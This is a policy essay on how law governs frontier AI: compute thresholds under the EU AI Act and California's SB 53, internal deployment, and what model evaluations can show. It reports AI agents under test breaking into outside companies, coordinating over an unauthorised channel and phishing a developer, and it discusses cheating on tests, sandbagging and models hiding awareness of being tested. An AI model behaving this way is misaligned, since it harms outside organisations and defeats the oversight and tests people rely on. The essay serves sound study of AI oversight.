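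Many of these devices will run on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished product, but the model's developer can change the model it runs on. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA wants to know how manufacturers could detect such changes. The agency also raises the possibility of files in which developers would voluntarily describe their models.

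None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers, and the FDA has not settled which agents count as devices. According to Covington, the agency issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. The agency can move faster case by case. The first predetermined change control plans emerged around 2020, years before Congress authorised them. Still, if the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, it could well arrive before the FDA issues its guidance on today's chatbots.

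Some dangers also fall outside every list of uses. Laws that regulate uses would cover an advanced system only through the particular jobs people gave it, such as practising medicine or hiring. They would not cover a loss of control, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers during a coding task.

### Thresholds for models

Lawmakers who regulate models need to identify the dangerous ones, preferably before developers train them. They cannot measure danger directly at that stage, so they use training compute as a proxy.

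The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute.

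A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. For many language models a good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens, or words and word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four.

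Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a reported figure that agrees with this estimate. It is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the Californian one, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California does not count it as a frontier model. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% in the estimate, which would put this model between about 2.7 and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the European threshold and below the Californian one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, falls below both.

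In the EU, the threshold creates only a presumption. The developer can argue that its model, although large, does not match the most advanced ones. The developer cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

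### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules that depend on compute. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency improves threefold a year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 / 3^t after t years, or about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A developer could then use a ninth of the computation to match the first model that crossed California's threshold, and SB 53 would not apply to the new model. The new model would only just exceed the European threshold. A year later, a model with the same ability would take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below that threshold too.

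The 10^25 FLOP threshold also covers too many models, because as companies spend more on training, models well behind the frontier pass it. The EU can correct this error fairly easily, since the developer of a mediocre large model has every reason to come forward and contest the classification, while the developer of a small but dangerous model has no such reason to come forward.

Reinforcement learning makes the computation harder to measure. SB 53 explicitly includes it, and the Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. But the 6ND formula covers only the tokens on which the developer trains the model. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates many attempts at each task, most of which may be useless. The Commission's rule for privately generated training data suggests that all these attempts count, because a developer that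 generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Computation used to train the separate models that score the attempts does not count, nor does computation for experiments that only taught the researchers something.

Even an accurate count of training computation could miss a large gain in a model's ability. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the extra training that prepares a model to benefit from longer reasoning can take very little computation and still greatly improve its performance.

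Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses after it is deployed. A user can pay for a longer chain of reasoning, or for many attempts from which software picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a system that uses these methods. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but there is little dispute that computation during use can replace some training. Tools and memory also add capability that a count of training computation misses. A model's legal classification therefore stays the same whether its customers buy more or less capability from it.

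Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's skill. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computation used to train the large model does not count towards the small one's total, although the computation used to generate private training data does. If a developer spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the large model and 5 × 10^24 on the small one, including generating its training data, only the large model exceeds the threshold.

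In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's open-weight model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the change is significant. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. SB 53 covers a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. A small firm could therefore probably remove an open-weight frontier model's safeguards by fine-tuning without becoming a regulated developer under either law.

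### The case for counting compute anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this but reply that the threshold is only a first filter. It identifies the models that deserve a closer look, and other measures then establish what those models can do. Ansari, who surveys the dispute, finds that critics and sympathisers largely agree that thresholds are useful for screening but inadequate as the only basis for regulation.

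Compute has several advantages as a filter. Developers must plan and buy it in advance, so the EU can require them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, in some cases before training is complete. The threshold also exempts nearly everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That frequency is out of date, since Anthropic alone finished three models between July and October 2026, but the number of companies is still small. Finally, a compute count does not depend on how a model behaves in tests, so a model could not lower it by deliberately doing badly in an evaluation.

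SB 53 lists qualities that a good definition should have. Developers should be able to tell before training whether it applies to them, it should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute does well on the first two but is harder to verify. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that companies do not necessarily disclose their training compute or even track it exactly.

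The defence works as long as the filter catches too many models rather than too few. A company whose model is classified unnecessarily has to do some extra paperwork and testing, but a missed model may get no outside scrutiny. Efficiency gains, distillation and computation at the time of use all make missed models more likely. A regulator could lower the threshold every year to compensate, but more ordinary developers would have to comply each time, and the rules would lose the light burden that made compute attractive as a filter.

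### Capability, company or point of use

A law can instead specify the capability that lawmakers are worried about. The EU already does this as a second route. The Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This could cover a distilled model or one that reasons with little compute. But somebody first has to notice the model and gather evidence about it, and the duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, so designation takes effect later than a threshold would. It also depends on the quality of the tests used to assess the model.

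Regulating the company would avoid arguments over where one model ends and the next begins. Once a developer qualified, the law could cover all its work, including small distilled models and improvements that took little computation. Revenue is also easy to check. SB 53 takes this approach only in part, because its revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. Revenue is a weak measure, though, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a model of any size and owe only the lighter duties. California's legislators evidently saw a version of this problem, since the statute includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

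Ansari proposes adding controls where a model runs. Cloud companies already keep customer records and could, for instance, check who is buying unusual amounts of computation. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that commercial technology for 15 of them is already in use, but they are ready only if the company cooperates. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and controls at a cloud company do nothing about a model on someone's own computer. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed exactly on five and was more cautious on the other two.

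### Coverage and pace

The EU can update its model rules faster than its rules on uses. The Commission can change the compute threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, but the Legislature would still have to pass any change. An annual review would be quick by the standards of most law, but if efficiency triples each year, developers would need only a third of the compute by the next review to build a model as capable as one at the threshold.

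Thresholds would probably cover the first advanced system if it came from one of the largest training runs and its developer sold it in places that have these laws. Whether the laws apply before a sale is a separate question. Later developers would be harder to cover. On the same assumption about efficiency, a much smaller company could reproduce the system below the threshold within two or three years, or possibly sooner through distillation. A developer that stays out of the European market is outside the AI Act's model rules, whatever its size.

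Laws that regulate uses cover these followers better. A company that sells software to diagnose disease must satisfy the FDA, no matter who trained the underlying model or how little computation it took. But these laws help only when someone sells the system for a purpose they list. If a criminal runs a small, capable model at home, neither kind of law requires anyone to check the model first. The remaining protections are criminal law and the target's own defences.

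## Rules for models in training, testing and internal use

Most AI law applies once someone sells or releases a product, but a frontier model can do harm while it is still inside the company that developed it. Testers connect the model to tools and give it difficult tasks, sometimes including cyberattacks, and if the barriers around the test fail, it may attack real computers. Employees use the model for their own work, which can give it access to the company's code and computing power. Thieves could also steal the model's weights.

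The period before a model's release can be long. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that a developer could keep a model for internal use permanently. A rule that applies only from release would not have covered GPT-4 during those six months, and would never cover a model that stays inside the company. Pistillo uses "internal deployment" for anything from a model that helps an employee with a small task to a future system that runs large parts of the company on its own.

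### The intrusions of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

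The first accounts also understated the scale. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described a single agent running on two OpenAI models. After an independent investigation, METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. If so, this was the same kind of accident as the racing game in which an agent collected points instead of winning, except that here the agents attacked an outside company.

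On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, about three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed and reported an intrusion in the spring, other developers would have had good reason to check their own tests before July.

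The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem within two weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when it ran its own tests of hacking ability between 25 and 28 July. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) summarises the institute's incident report, which was published on 4 August. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and sent targeted phishing emails to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute's security team noticed the outgoing traffic and contained the incident within about an hour.

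An hour is much shorter than a week or several months, which suggests that the companies could have avoided much of their delay. But the institute detected the activity only after it had reached the outside world.

Regulators learned of only some of these events from the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the EU as the AI Act requires. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty does little to reveal incidents that the companies have not noticed.

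### Whether California's law covered the incidents

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. An event qualifies if it meets any one of the four clauses in the statute's definition.

| Clause | Facts of the summer | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or modification or removal of, a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury | No |
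| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Intrusions into four organisations, with no known damage on a catastrophic scale | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Agents acted outside their developers' direction, but with no known injury | No |
| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents coordinated through an unauthorised channel and attacked an outside company | Arguable |

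The second clause depends on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also requires the model to be doing something on a specified list, which includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the control of its developer or user. The attack on Hugging Face involved both of these behaviors, but the damage was too small for the clause to apply.

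The fourth clause is harder to dismiss, and it is the only one that requires neither an injury nor a disaster. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably does not apply. Arguably, an attack by some 700 coordinated agents also demonstrates an increased risk of catastrophe, since unsupervised cyberattacks are on the statute's list. Deception is harder to show, because agents that use a forbidden channel have got round a control but have not necessarily deceived anyone. The argument is weaker still for Anthropic's models, because a model does not have to deceive its testers to use access they left open by mistake.

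*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the Hugging Face attack to fall below the reporting threshold. This is clearly right on three of the four clauses and defensible on the fourth. A developer could have argued for reporting the attack, but it also had a reasonable legal excuse not to.

California nearly had a broader rule. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, after eight of California's members of Congress intervened, which is unusual for a state bill. SB 1047 would have required reports of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", so the Hugging Face attack would very likely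 have qualified. Wiener says Newsom should have signed SB 1047, and OpenAI has since asked for amendments to SB 53.

A narrow definition has some merit. Agents under test do unauthorised things fairly often, as the British figures show, and an agency that received a report on each incident might overlook the serious ones. But legislators could exclude trivial cases without waiting for deaths. They could, for example, require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems, whatever the damage.

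SB 53's rules are stronger before an incident than after one. Its thresholds are based on training and revenue, so developers that meet them are covered whether or not they release the model. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These duties apply early enough to matter, but the statute does not define internal use, and a developer might argue that testing doesn't count. The duties also only require developers to describe and assess risk, so a company can meet them and still run a badly isolated test.

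### The EU's exemption for research and testing

The EU AI Act, unlike SB 53, does not mention internal use explicitly, so whether it applies depends on how lawyers read its general rules on scope. The two exemptions that matter most are in Article 2. Article 2(6) altogether exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model or system before it is on the market or in service.

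Legislators created the exemptions to protect scientific freedom. Developers also find dangerous abilities by testing for them, so a law that made testing burdensome could leave people knowing less about the risks. Researchers remain subject to other laws, but those may not help much with the intrusions, because computer crime generally requires intent and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have intended them.

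Pistillo thinks the best reading of the Act covers most internal use. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo takes "supplying" to mean making available, so on his reading a company that gives its European staff a new agent has put it into service, even if no customer has seen it. He thinks internal use could also fall under the Act's rules for organisations that use AI systems in the EU and for systems whose output is used there. The rule on output could matter most for a company whose researchers all work in California.

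On this reading, the Article 2(8) exemption ends when staff start using the system, though earlier activity stays outside the Act. After that, Article 2(6) exempts the system only if scientific research is its sole purpose. Pistillo considers the whole matter an open question.

One weakness is that "putting into service" refers to AI systems, such as an agent with its tools, while the heaviest duties apply to the general-purpose model inside the system. For models, the Act's rule on scope mentions only placing them on the market. A company might therefore accept that its internal agent is in service but deny that the model has been placed on the market. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, helps to answer that argument. It exempts a company's own model from the model rules when the company uses it only for internal processes that affect neither its products nor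 people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot create a duty on their own, so a court might still side with the company.

The summer's incidents are a harder case because they happened during testing, and even Pistillo's reading leaves out tests that a developer runs before it puts a model to use. The exemption covers only work done before release, so a company could not easily rely on it for a model that was already on sale in Europe when the test began. Anthropic would have a much stronger claim to the exemption for its internal model. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase to mean a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory for its intended purpose. A test that reaches the real world by accident does not obviously count.

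*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who go further and say that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. The best reply is in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the *development* of those models as well as from their sale and use. That requirement would make little sense if all development were exempt. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show compliance, covers a model's whole life, including the time before release. Its signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. According to Soares, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

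These positions conflict less than they seem to. If a company brings a model to the European market, or plans to, the Act probably requires it to have managed the risks of development too. If the company never intends to release the model, that argument is much weaker, and the answer depends on how the dispute about internal use is resolved. Until a court rules, a company has a plausible case for resisting the Commission over tests, the stage at which the agents attacked outsiders.

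### The AI Office's information requests

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that the timing was "an uncomfortable coincidence". The AI Act's duties for these models had already applied for a year, but until August the Office relied on what the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues.

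The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Wright and to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That cannot be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes.

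One set of questions, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of the most advanced models. Another, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but on 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Office documents voluntarily. Constantin writes that the Office found these documents insufficient, citing a Euronews report that her outlet had not verified.

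On the same day, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement and the difficulty of monitoring models.

The second round followed on Friday 6 November and went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. This time the Office asked directly how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, and asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the Office had seen individual incident reports but lacked an overall picture.

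Almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the regulator was still asking how many incidents there had been. That is not especially slow for a new authority, but Anthropic finished three new models in roughly the same period. The Office also depends on companies to cooperate before a release. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

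The requests show that the Commission is willing to ask about tests, regardless of how lawyers read Article 2(8). Virkkunen said that information requests are always the first step and that formal investigations could follow. If one does, the companies may have to decide whether to contest the Act's scope in court. A ruling would be useful to all sides but would probably take years.

### AI systems that do AI research

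A developer can also use a model to help build the next one. Pistillo calls this an important and potentially concerning internal use, because models that train their successors could raise capabilities faster than people can understand or audit the results. The model might never leave the company's computers, and a perfectly isolated test environment would not remove the concern, because the company has chosen to use the model this way.

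In 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security pointed out that people had still intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the system needs a good deal of supervision.

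The same month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led, so the figure would be too high if those models overestimated AI's contribution. The two companies' numbers measure different things, so nobody can use them to tell which company is further along.

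METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. The assessment depended on Anthropic's consent. No law required the company to give METR access or to release the evidence it redacted.

Existing law requires companies to disclose some information to governments. In the EU, they must notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold, sometimes well before release. The Code of Practice also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Its signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model that describes the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The report must also outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. If companies report fully, the Office will know more about automated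 AI research than any outsider does now.

But the Code ties that report to placing the model on the market, so a developer might never report on a model it keeps for its own research. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, and show compliance in some other way.

In California, the summaries of risk from internal use cover automated research only if the developer thinks it could contribute to a catastrophe as defined in the statute. A company that doubled its rate of progress and judged the danger small would not have to tell the state. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law. This exemption protects security and trade secrets, but it leaves outside researchers with only what the companies choose to publish. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel. Both rely on an employee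 recognising the problem and taking a personal risk to report it.

Suppose a company trains an advanced system to do AI research and decides never to sell it. SB 53 would apply because the company's training runs and revenue bring it within the law. In Europe, the company could argue that Article 2(6) exempts the system because its sole purpose is scientific research. Pistillo considers this the most complicated of the three objections he examines. The argument would be weak if the system's research went into products for sale, but the Commission would first have to find out that the system existed and what it was for.

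California would learn of the system sooner if the company assessed its risks and kept to the quarterly schedule. Even then, the company could have used the system to build a stronger one during the three months before California received the summary.

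## What tests of a model can and cannot show

Developers rely heavily on evaluations when they write risk summaries for California and model reports for the AI Office, and when they decide whether to release a model. A *capability test* measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer. A *propensity test* measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. To test propensity, the UK AI Security Institute gave three of Anthropic's Claude models research tasks aimed at adjusting the behaviour and autonomy of hypothetical future models, and looked for attempts to sabotage the work. Testers need both kinds of test because a model may be able to sabotage research but never try, or may try and do it badly.

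### From a threat to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides a typical capability evaluation into four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design *proxy tasks* that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to complete them. If it succeeds, the developer takes an agreed action, such as withholding the model or pausing its training until the risk is under control. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which shares much of his pessimism.

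Suppose the threat is that criminals use a model to break into company networks. Testers cannot let the model attack a real company, so they build a practice network with known flaws. This test is a good proxy only if a model that fails it would also fail on a real network. A model that could not exploit the flaws would fail the test, but it would still be dangerous if it could talk an employee into revealing a password.

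Getting the model's best performance on these tasks is called *elicitation*. Testers connect the model to tools through a *scaffold*, the software that runs it in a loop, and adjust the instructions and time limits. They may also train it further on the task. Some use a version without safety training, because otherwise they might mistake a refusal to hack for an inability to hack. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR produces its best-known measurements. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but broken infrastructure and faulty tasks usually extend this to at least a week or two.

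Software then scores each run. A model can pass by exploiting a fault in the test, so METR also searches the runs for cheating using language models and keywords, and several people review any suspected cases.

### Why success proves more than failure

As Rost pointed out, a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failure may mean only that the testers did not bring the ability out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. After another team built a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

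When a model fails a test for a skill, how strongly that suggests it lacks the skill depends on how likely the testers were to find it if it was there. Suppose they think it equally likely that a model has a dangerous skill or lacks it. If their methods would reveal the skill nine times out of ten, the model's failure lowers the probability that it has the skill from 50% to about 9%. If their methods would reveal it only three times out of ten, the probability falls to about 41%. Testers rarely know how likely their methods are to reveal a skill, and the people who first ran GPT-4 Turbo on that benchmark would probably have overestimated that chance.

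Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could in principle solve this problem for misuse, because they only need to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, rather than everything it can do. Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that never refuses. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, and they may not be enough against a state with its own experts.

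A system that acts on its own is not limited by an attacker's skill and could use abilities that no person has managed to elicit. It could also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on tests. Further training can force a model to show a skill that people can demonstrate to it, such as exploiting known types of flaw, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Evaluators also cannot design a test for a threat that has not occurred to them.

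Forecasts about the next model are even weaker. The usual method is to look for *precursors*, easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one and leave time to prepare. The method fails if the precursor and the dangerous ability both appear between one round of tests and the next. Basic programming will probably come before writing well-hidden malicious code, but for most dangerous abilities nobody has established such an order.

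Forecasters have also misjudged how quickly models would improve. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast about tasks that models complete without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters predicted that the 50% time horizon for such tasks could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. They cannot be more precise because Astra completes nearly all of their tasks.

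### The ceiling of METR's task suite

METR has the same difficulty with its time horizons. For each model, it fits a curve relating the probability of success to the time a human expert needs for the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. To estimate this precisely, METR needs long tasks that the model often fails. As models improve, such tasks run out and the uncertainty grows. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. For Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months later, the estimate is 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

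The choice of tasks also affects estimates that are well below the ceiling. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different time horizons for the model, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

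| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. How to count cheating depends partly on the question being asked. An employer who wants honest work from the model should count it as failure. Someone worried about a system that breaks rules to reach its goal should be more hesitant to do that, because finding and exploiting a hidden weakness is a dangerous skill.

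METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Those are reasonable grounds, but the test METR had designed to measure autonomy contributed little to the decision.

METR does not publish a 99% time horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even 99% reliability is low for safety, because a system that behaves acceptably 99 times out of 100 would misbehave 100,000 times in ten million uses.

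### What a thousand clean runs allow

Suppose testers run a model n times, in situations like those of real use, and it never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n test runs without an incident, testers can be 95% confident that its true incident rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 incidents in ten million uses. That rate might be tolerable for rude answers but not for attacks on other people's computers. To rule out a rate above one in ten million with the same confidence, testers would need about 30 million clean runs.

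The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If repeats added no information, 1,000 runs, six at each of 167 tasks, would count as only 167, and the bound would rise to 1.8%.

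A model that recognises tests weakens the evidence further. Let a be the share of tests that it recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. Only the other n(1 − a) runs are informative about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real:

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − a))

If a model misbehaves only a tenth as often in tests as in use, 1,000 clean test runs show with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in at most about 3% of uses. That would still allow 300,000 incidents in ten million uses. If its misbehavior never appears in tests, it could pass every test and misbehave every time in use, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

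Scorers can also miss misbehaviour. If they notice only a share d of it, the bound becomes 3 / (n(1 − a)d), so noticing half of it doubles the bound. Governing advanced systems requires representative tests and competent judgement. Here, a measures how far the tests fall short of the first requirement, and d measures how well the scorers meet the second.

These bounds can also be too pessimistic. Testers often choose situations meant to provoke misbehaviour. Finding none there is better evidence than finding none on ordinary requests, provided that the testers have guessed correctly what makes the model misbehave and the model does not detect the test.

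### How often models recognise tests

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. When asked, models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which Needham and colleagues showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

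It is harder to establish whether a model considers, without prompting, that it might be in a test. Researchers mostly count how often it mentions a test in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This gives a minimum for how often it considers the possibility, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it. Models that do not reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested.

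Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), writing on OpenAI's research blog, traced how a model's reasoning about being tested develops. They ran alignment tests from Apollo Research on successive versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved during reinforcement learning on capabilities and before any safety training. The share of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. The model also reasoned more about hidden tests, graders and monitors. Longer reasoning does not explain the change, because in one of the tests this kind of reasoning increased while the length stayed roughly constant. The increase probably occurred because working out how a task will be graded helps a model score well on it.

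Later training made the evidence harder to interpret. One test gives the model a reason to falsify a log. Between a late stage of the capability training and the released model, misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to leave reasoning about graders and oversight out of its chain of thought.

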